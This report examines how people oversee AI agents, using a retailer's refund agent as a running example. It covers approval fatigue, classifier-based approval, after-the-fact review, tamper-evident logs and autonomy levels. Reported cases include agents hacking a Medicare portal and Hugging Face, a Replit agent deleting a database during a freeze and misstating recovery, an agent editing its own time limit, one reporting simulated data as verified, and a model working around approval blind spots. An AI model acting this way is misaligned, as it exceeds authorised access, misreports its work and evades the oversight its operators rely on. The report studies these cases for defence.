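In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are poorly prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI agents. Sterz and colleagues draw on Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) to explain how attention declines. When a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

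The refund agent is likely to produce it. A clerk spends two minutes on each request and the agent makes one error in 200, so the clerk sees a bad refund about once every seven working hours. If the clerk misses it, the money goes out and the customer has no reason to complain, so the clerk never learns of the mistake.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent error that the checks did not catch in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they had to decide when the code was ready to hand over, which this report calls prior approval.

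Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the error in, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall the participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, so the effect needs a larger test.

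The agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment was wrong in four of six tasks, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one bad refund in 200. They still missed most of the silent errors. The experiment does not isolate the effect of complacency, because it did not compare a reliable agent with an unreliable one.

Skill loss is slower and harder to demonstrate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites developers who say they have become distant from the code they must review, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither the developers' accounts nor the study shows that overseers catch fewer errors after a year in the job. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper argues that a search engine returns results for the user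 to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons to doubt that people will adapt, but only studies that follow overseers over time could settle the question.

The paper also suggests that tired reviewers could make agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and some of that feedback may come from people who approve without reading. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. The paper describes this feedback loop as a possibility and reports no case of it.

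People can also trust a system too little. Barot describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the human forecasts had up to twice the algorithm's error rate. After a week in which the system made many mistakes, the retailer's clerks might start rejecting valid refunds, so human approval can add errors as well as remove them.

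### Does a high approval rate mean careless review?

When a system keeps asking for permission, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of its permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes from the industry's evidence that oversight of each action is "already showing strain".

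For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. Respondents could report more than one habit. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

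The 93 per cent acceptance rate is consistent with careless review but does not prove it. Suppose one request in 100 would cause harm. The acceptance rates of a reviewer who catches every harmful request and one who catches none will differ by only one percentage point, provided they treat the other 99 alike. At the retailer, a perfect clerk would accept 99.5 per cent of the agent's proposals. Claude Code's users reject requests much more often than that clerk would, though they may reject some only because they want the work done another way.

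People may also save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Someone who quickly approves 50 file searches and then carefully checks the one deletion has a high acceptance rate but may be reviewing sensibly. However, these figures are self-reported and come from a sample recruited through professional contacts and social media. Dissanayake and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on people's confidence in their own checking.

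Like planted errors, requests that people ought to refuse are a better test of oversight. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. Thirty of 34 people approved one of these, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were happy for the agent to make it. But they also let through about a third of the other six, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

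There is less direct evidence on live supervision. The Singapore Consensus describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator agent, which requires users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Users who are required to watch still have to decide when to look. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight people who had used agents with different interfaces. Six said that being able to take over left them unsure when to check. They risked missing an error if they looked away, but watching constantly undermined the value of automation. Experienced users often shift from approving actions to interrupting them, but an interruption only helps if the person notices the problem in time.

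### Letting software approve

Automated approval is an alternative to asking a person to approve every action and to running actions without approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model acts as a classifier and judges actions before they run. Actions that only read information skip this check, as do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to review and reverse. The classifier's decision is based on the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's own explanations. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and asks for human input.

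Anthropic's figures for the classifier's two stages show a trade-off between interruptions and missed dangers. The first stage is quick and biased towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flags.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
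| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With both stages, the classifier interrupts harmless work about 20 times less often than the first stage would alone, but it misses more than twice as many "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

The 0.4 per cent figure is fairly precise because it corresponds to about 40 blocked actions out of 10,000. The 17 per cent figure is much less certain. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions also come only from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude anything that nobody noticed. Neither figure measures how often agents attempt such actions, which is needed to estimate how many get through in a month.

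Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. It does not recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. These statements do not establish how many people review that carefully, and Anthropic has not published a test comparing people with the classifier on the same actions.

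Yan's experiment comes closer to a comparison. In one group, a model decided which actions could run and which needed a person's approval. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. But participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of those seven actions, slightly less than participants who decided all 18 requests themselves.

The retailer might still gain a good deal from this arrangement. If a classifier had the same error rates as Anthropic's and sent whatever it blocked to a clerk, the clerk would see about 40 of the 9,950 sound refunds and about 41 of the 50 bad ones. Reviewing them would take less than three hours a month, and a clerk who finds errors in about half the cases has good reason to stay alert. However, the error rates may not carry over, because Anthropic's classifier judges whether the user authorised an action, while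 the retailer's would have to judge whether a delivery date is right.

A check against independent records, such as the courier's, may suit the retailer better. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from and compares a proposed action with the user's restrictions. It detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 per cent, with little disruption to legitimate work.

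### Remedies that researchers have tested

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a better approval screen helps people refuse unsafe proposals. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, and each person judged six safe and six unsafe proposals.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
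| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with either of the last two screens. Half of the proposals were unsafe, far more than a clerk would normally see. Each review took 17 seconds longer with the fullest screen than with the simplest, which would add about 47 hours a month for 10,000 refunds.

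A clearer display can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a new interface for finding errors in an agent's work and found that it raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. This may be because the interface showed prominent green ticks beside requirements that it had wrongly confirmed.

Well-timed checks can save work on long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake at step three of ten, a person who checks only at the end has eight steps to redo, while a person who checks after step five has three. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total expected time, including the time people spend checking, finding the error, correcting it and repeating the work. Forty-eight people tried it, and 81 per cent preferred it to checking at the end. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time. These results don't show whether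 people also miss fewer errors. The retailer would gain little from better timing, since a refund has only one step that moves money.

Reducing prompts is not enough to improve protection. In Yan's third group, people set standing rules for whether the agent could spend, send, delete or read private data freely, had to ask first, or was forbidden to do so. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that people blocked also fell, to about 40 per cent. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat less secure. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic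 actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. For the retailer, this favours firm limits on what the agent may do over asking its clerks to be more careful.

Another remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, which Barot describes, both good and bad advice affected doctors' diagnoses, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a person. Barot suggests the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet reached their own view, not because they deferred to machines. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for some time before they decide partly counters this effect, although people like the system less as a result. They also suggest withholding the machine's answer until the person has decided. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of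 the Loop* adds that a record of the person's judgement gives auditors something to compare.

If the clerks did this for all 10,000 refunds, they would be doing the work the retailer bought the agent to do. The retailer could instead hide the agent's answer for 200 requests a month and have the clerks decide those from the order records. This would keep the clerks in practice and take just under seven hours a month, at two minutes per request.

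## What does review after the fact find, and what does it miss?

Many people who work with AI agents already leave most of their checking until the agent has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and those who did mostly glanced at its log. They had much more to say about reviewing the finished code.

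The researchers suspect that the developers could skip live supervision because they split their work into small tasks, which an agent finished quickly. Stepping in partway also tended to go badly. One developer found that an agent did not recover after being corrected, so the only remedy was to stop it and start again. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and people who now give agents longer tasks may supervise them differently. Developers also usually review code before they release it, so a mistake they find means redoing some work, whereas the retailer's reviewer sees a refund only after the money has been paid.

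### From record to repair

A reviewer who examines the $180 refund for the headphones has five things to do:

1. Collect the record. The reviewer gathers the customer's message, the order, the courier's delivery scans, the policy in force that day, every lookup the agent made and the bank's confirmation of the payment.
2. Reconstruct what happened. With the entries in order, the reviewer sees that the agent asked for the order's delivery date, received two dates and used the later one.
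3. Compare it with what the retailer asked for. The policy allows 30 days from the delivery of the item that the customer is returning. The headphones had arrived 44 days earlier.
4. Judge it. The refund was wrong, but the reviewer also has to decide whether the agent misread one confusing message or has a fault that will recur. Many orders arrive in two parcels, so this one will recur.
5. Repair it. The retailer decides whether to ask for the $180 back, has the lookup corrected and searches earlier refunds for the same mix-up.

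Reconstructing what AI agents did can take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. Such logs often don't show why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint.

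It helps to review a failed run from the beginning, because the first error often comes early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. In 88 of those runs, people had already marked the step they considered the decisive mistake. Across these 88, the median first error came 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 37 of them, the first error came before the marked step, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. An AI model did the tracing. Its answer was within one step of the one people had marked in 52 of the 88 runs, but Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how far human readers would agree with it.

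The records often contained what a reviewer would need to find the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, the agents had this evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

A repair has to fix the cause of the error. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

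### A correct result from the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists run the agents under fixed conditions and examine their results, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

In one task, an agent had to use data from videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly, then averages those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

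When the researchers reviewed the AI's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different set of flies, the same shortcut could easily have produced a wrong answer.

The retailer's agent can also make the right decision by accident. Suppose another customer's headphones arrived 20 days ago and the cable 12 days ago. The agent again reads the cable's date and pays a refund, which this customer is owed. A reviewer who checks only whether the refund was correct will miss the fault. Checking which date the agent used will reveal it, even though this case cost the retailer nothing.

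The lead researcher described another error that a quick look can miss. To label whether a fly's leg is on the ground or moving, an agent has to line up several files frame by frame. The programming language Python numbers the first frame 0, and MATLAB numbers it 1. If the agent passes data from one to the other without correcting for this, every label shifts by one frame and may describe the wrong moment. The program runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

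Passi and Singh discuss this case as a problem for people who monitor an agent during its work, but it is just as much of a problem afterwards, because the finished graph looks the same. The researcher can do a quick check by plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternate, as they do in a walking fly. This catches many faults from earlier in the analysis but misses a shift of one frame, because the legs still alternate. A retailer could have the same problem with time zones. If the agent counts a parcel delivered late on Monday evening as Tuesday's, some customers get 31 days, and no individual refund looks odd.

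From this fieldwork and related research, Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge. The reviewer understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what counts as doing the task properly.
- Observation. The reviewer can see and interpret the steps, assumptions and data behind a result, as well as the result itself.
- Control. People can limit the agent's tools and data, require confirmation for certain actions and forbid others.
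- Intervention. People can stop, redirect or reverse the agent's work in time to matter.

They argue that intervention depends on the other three. They also argue that companies tend to build the four in the wrong proportions, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. Intervention is the weakest of the four in after-the-fact supervision.

### How reviewers miss errors

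The developers in the Microsoft interviews used four shortcuts to review finished work. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed code, explanations and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know enough to judge the work, they trusted the agent, and one developer gained confidence by giving two agents the same request and seeing them agree.

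These shortcuts save a lot of reading, and the researchers consider them necessary because agents produce more than anyone can inspect. But the shortcuts fail in predictable places. A test that compares only final values would pass the result based on one fly. Two agents that interpret an order record in the same way will give the same date for the cable, even if that date is wrong.

Some developers felt they had to review all of an agent's code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Others let agents run freely when the project was only a prototype.

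Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where checking failed among 36 participants, who missed most of a coding agent's silent errors but usually felt confident. The participants reviewed finished code before handing it over, but finding an error in completed work is much the same after handover.

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic tests | 65 |
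| Examined a risk that the task itself raised | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. Most of the losses happened because people checked the wrong thing, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they saw the evidence but misread it.

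In one task, which could arise at the retailer, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. A reviewer's catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. Participants fixed this one in 75 per cent of cases, but they fixed the hardest of the six in only 8 per cent.

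Feedback may help people fix more errors. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They targeted their checks better but did not check more often, and their confidence barely changed. Practice or differences between the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

### Software that directs the reviewer's attention

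If people mostly check the wrong parts of an agent's work, software could suggest which parts to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pick out the decisions in a long task that a person should verify, along with the evidence for each.

Sun and colleagues' program first cuts the record into pieces and keeps a reference to each piece's source. It then groups the pieces into units, each containing a request, what the agent did about it and how it responded, and arranges the units by task. For program code, each unit consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The program uses fixed rules, not an AI model, so no model can invent an entry at this stage. An AI model called the monitor then reads the organised record and lists the decisions it identifies as important.

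Sun and colleagues tested eight models in three ways. In the first test, they deleted requirements from 100 task descriptions, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the description no longer covered. In the second, they changed each of 100 programs in five ways that contradicted the documentation but still passed the existing tests. In the third, they took 100 real sessions between people and coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

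The table gives the average scores of the eight models, on scales from 0 to 1. The scales differ between tests, so the useful comparison is between the raw and the organised record.

| Test | Locating the evidence: raw record | Locating the evidence: organised | Identifying the decision or change: raw record | Identifying the decision or change: organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
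| Silent changes | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Users' later objections | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Organising the record helped the monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. In the real sessions, they found at least one correct piece of evidence about 56 per cent of the time with the organised record, compared with 51 per cent with the raw record. For three of the models, the rate with the raw record fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest third, where organising the record added about 11 percentage points.

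Sun and colleagues also connected the method to the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one task, a program passed a check that it could reach an online service because it had reused a saved reply instead of contacting the service. In all five tasks, Codex reported the problem when using the review tool and did not report it without the tool. Five selected cases illustrate what the tool can do but cannot establish how often it would help.

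At these success rates, the retailer could use such a monitor to decide which cases a reviewer reads first, but it could not assume that an unflagged refund is correct. The scores come from software engineering, where records are longer and more varied than refund records, so the retailer would have to test the monitor on its own cases.

A second AI can also review the finished work. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had one company's agent review another's, which produced a significant finding in 8 of 20 rounds of work. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. Their tests of the review system itself may be more useful. An earlier version had reported success when the reviewing agent received only part of the material, and because of another fault, the system counted a review as complete although the reviewing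 program had ended with an error. A "pass" from an automated reviewer is therefore worth little unless separate software confirms that the reviewer received the whole record and finished reading it.

### A record the agent cannot change

An agent's own explanations are the least reliable part of the record that reviewers depend on. Passi and Singh warn that these explanations can be incomplete, inaccurate or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. One developer in the Microsoft interviews estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10 per cent of the time, and said that its confidence made those cases impossible to spot. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which weakens any review that relies on reading that reasoning.

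*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of records from a coding agent's work on nine software features in seven projects, ran into this difficulty. For one project, the review data came from a record kept by the agent that coordinated the work, and the researchers had no transcript to check it against. Their extraction script gives the same result every time, but they acknowledge that its inputs were incomplete. An AI agent also did the analysis, using logs written by the same kind of agent.

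An agent with permission to edit its log could change what the log records, which would be worse than leaving gaps. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI of The AI Scientist, a system that runs research from idea to written paper. When experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This incident involved a time limit rather than a log, but the retailer should assume that its agent may change anything it can.

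Other systems therefore have to write the record. The bank's system can record each payment, and the courier's system can record each delivery. A separate logging service, running under an account that the agent cannot access, can record every lookup the agent makes. The service can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match.

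These codes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. The retailer can find such events by comparing totals. If the bank sent 9,212 refunds in a month and the log contains 9,200 decisions to pay, 12 payments have no recorded decision, and a reviewer should look at those first.

The retailer may also find that its software supplier holds the records it needs. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations insist on access to logs, independent assessment and data retention rules before adopting an agent, so that they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill after something goes wrong. They also recommend defining in advance what counts as an incident, and including cases like the single fly, where the method fails but nobody breaks into anything. The records have to last longer than it takes to detect a problem. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, a reviewer who discovers the date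 mix-up in week seven cannot reconstruct the first cases.

### Harm before anyone looks

Even a perfect record does not help until someone examines it. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the Australian government's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

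- 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacks the usual safeguards of the company's public models, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from another agency, then hacks the Medicare portal.
- By 12 August. OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs.
- 10 September. OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
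- 11 September. The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September. They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

The later review found the breach, and OpenAI told the agency that it had seen no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. But the weakness in the portal evidently remained for almost three months after the agent used it, and someone malicious could have found it in that time.

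Slow detection explains only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, at least 29 passed after OpenAI had documented what happened. The email went to a general inbox, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days later. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting such incidents. An organisation that relies on later review also needs to know in advance whom to tell about a serious finding, inside the organisation and among the people affected.

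OpenAI found another breach sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of it a week after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Both cases involve an AI developer's internal agents, so they are not typical of customer service. But they suggest that a retailer with far fewer specialists should not expect to notice every fault within days. The number of wrong refunds it pays before noticing a fault depends partly on how many decisions its reviewers examine.

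### The advantages of hindsight

A reviewer can find patterns by comparing hundreds of cases that a live supervisor would see one at a time. A clerk at the retailer has little reason to connect bad refunds that come up far apart. A reviewer who sorts a month's known errors by the number of parcels in each order can see that every order had two. The retailer can then find the remaining cases from earlier months by searching for every refund that the agent paid more than 30 days after the courier delivered the item.

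Wang and colleagues found one such pattern by accident while going through the failed runs of one multi-agent system. Repeatedly, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They searched all 58 runs of that system and found the crash in 26, of which 25 ended with such an answer. The original labellers had attributed 21 of those 25 failures to a different agent, most often the one that browsed the web. Comparing the runs pointed to a fault in the surrounding software that had looked like an agent's mistake in each run alone.

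Some harm also comes only from a combination of steps. OpenAI describes incidents with a long-running model in which each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. It warns that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Software can do this while an agent is still working, so later review is not the only way to catch such harm. But some sequences take months. If a customer claims a faulty item every two weeks, always for less than $200, each claim falls within the agent's limits, and only someone who looks back over the account will see a dozen claims in half a year.

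Later reviewers can also take more time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent making the correction. Prior approval takes the retailer 333 hours a month. If it used those hours to review 500 refunds instead, each review could last 40 minutes, which is enough time to call the courier, reread the policy or ask a colleague.

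Finally, a later reviewer knows what happened after the decision. When the agent refunds the customer for headphones they have promised to send back, nobody can tell whether the parcel will arrive. A month later, warehouse staff can check whether it did. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of information when they treated users' later objections as the correct answers in their third test. This method includes only decisions that users noticed and disliked.

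Outcomes can also mislead. In the single fly case, a bad method gave a good result, and a sound refund can turn out badly if the post office loses the return. A fair reviewer judges the agent on the information it had or could have looked up at the time, and uses outcomes mainly to choose which cases to open. A wrongly refused refund may have no visible outcome, because the retailer keeps the money and many customers give up without complaining. Reviewers therefore have to deliberately select some refusals to check, including ones nobody has disputed.

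## Which decisions may be left to review after the fact?

A reviewer who checks a refund a month later has better evidence than the clerk would have had, but the money has already been paid out. Whether such a late review is acceptable depends on the decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for how much autonomy an AI system may have for each kind of action. Ghanem wrote it for software security, where AI models now write code, defend networks and look for weaknesses to exploit. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment, but its criteria are general enough to try on the refund agent.

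### Five criteria and a maximum level

Ghanem judges each kind of action separately, by five properties:

- Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong. The wrong refund for the headphones costs the retailer $180.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. The retailer can ask for the money back, and some customers will return it.
- Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. A clerk needs two minutes, and a refund can usually wait a day.
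- Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the model that acted. The courier's delivery records provide one.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an opponent can shape the information that the system acts on. Customers write the messages that the refund agent reads, and a few of them are fraudsters.

Ghanem wants organisations to measure how independent a check is. When the checker is itself an AI model, the measure is the share of the first system's errors that the checker misses, divided by the share it misses of errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the checker finds the system's own errors as easily as planted ones. Suppose a second AI model misses 10 per cent of planted errors but 40 per cent of the refund agent's, because it misreads two-parcel orders in the same way as the agent. The ratio is then 4. If the agent makes 100 errors a month, the checker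 misses 40, whereas the retailer would have expected it to miss 10 based on the planted errors.

The five properties together determine the highest level of autonomy that an action may have.

| Level | Who does what | When an action may have this level |
|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | The system acts. People hear about it afterwards or not at all. | Undoing it is automatic and fast, the harm would be small, a strong independent check exists, and adversarial exposure is low. |
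| L3, bounded autonomy | The system acts within limits. A person can stop it and audits a sample afterwards. | It is easy to undo or to verify, and there is no time for a person to review it first. Actions that meet all but one of the L4 conditions also qualify. |
| L2, approved autonomy | A person approves each action. | The harm would be severe or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review. |
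| L1, advisory | The system proposes. A person decides and acts. | Independent checks are weak, and either the harm would be severe or adversarial exposure is high. |
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps using information from the system. | Ghanem sets no conditions. |

L2 is the last level that requires prior approval. At L3 the system is supervised live and reviewed later, while at L4 later review is the only supervision, if there is any. Ghanem reserves some decisions for people at every level, including changing a system's limits, retraining a model and switching off a control. The refund agent could therefore never raise its own limit from $200 to $2,000, however good its record.

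In Ghanem's examples, a security system may block a suspicious source of network traffic at L3 if the block expires automatically. It may also attack an isolated copy of the company's software at L3 to look for weaknesses. Attacking the live software or writing the code that controls who can log in requires approval (L2). Disconnecting a live server from the network is L3 if the company has tested an automatic way to restore it, and L2 otherwise.

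The $180 refund is a borderline case. The harm is small and the courier's records offer a strong check, but fraudsters can influence what the agent reads, so the refund fails the L4 condition on adversarial exposure. If the retailer can quickly recover nearly all wrong refunds, that is the only L4 condition the refund fails, and it qualifies for L3. If recovery is slow or partial and the retailer classes reversibility as low, the refund fails two conditions and belongs at L2. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to an accountable person in each organisation, who has to record them. He acknowledges that this makes organisations hard to compare. It would also let a retailer set its thresholds to justify employing fewer clerks.

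The conditions for L3 are looser than Ghanem's own description of it. Read literally, they would let a system take a severe and irreversible action without approval if an independent check exists and nobody has time to review the action. But he says L3 covers only reversible actions with bounded consequences, and he argues that a system should not be able to take an action outside its limits, even an urgent one. The stricter reading is more sensible because an automatic check can confirm that an action followed the system's rules, but this doesn't help if the rules were wrong and nobody can undo the result.

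### Why reversibility comes first

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". A retailer can budget for that cost and compare it with the cost of preventing the error.

Ghanem illustrates this with an incident from July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a Replit coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Ghanem attributes the recovery to a snapshot, an earlier copy kept by the platform. Replit responded by separating test data from live data, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

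The incident supports Ghanem's ranking, but it also shows that people may not know whether an action is reversible until they try to reverse it. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud provider Railway, describes a similar case there from April 2026 in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer's agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the production database. Deleting the database from Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface, where deletion took effect at once.

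The command also made the backups look unavailable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the customer, PocketOS, at first understood from Railway that nobody could recover the data. Railway later recovered it and has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the programming interface.

A company therefore cannot classify "delete a database" as reversible or irreversible without knowing how the system will do it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. In their experiments with files, databases, web browsers and Git, a system for tracking versions of code, recovery depended on what had been saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery route people used. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their class differed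 from the one implied by the tool's own label. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched Waghmare and Sufi's. Given this disagreement, the retailer would do better to test whether it can recover a refund than to rely on a label.

Such classes can still help in deciding when to ask for approval. In recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi's program stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 attacks that they could trace to an action. A simpler program that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18 of them. The better protection added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

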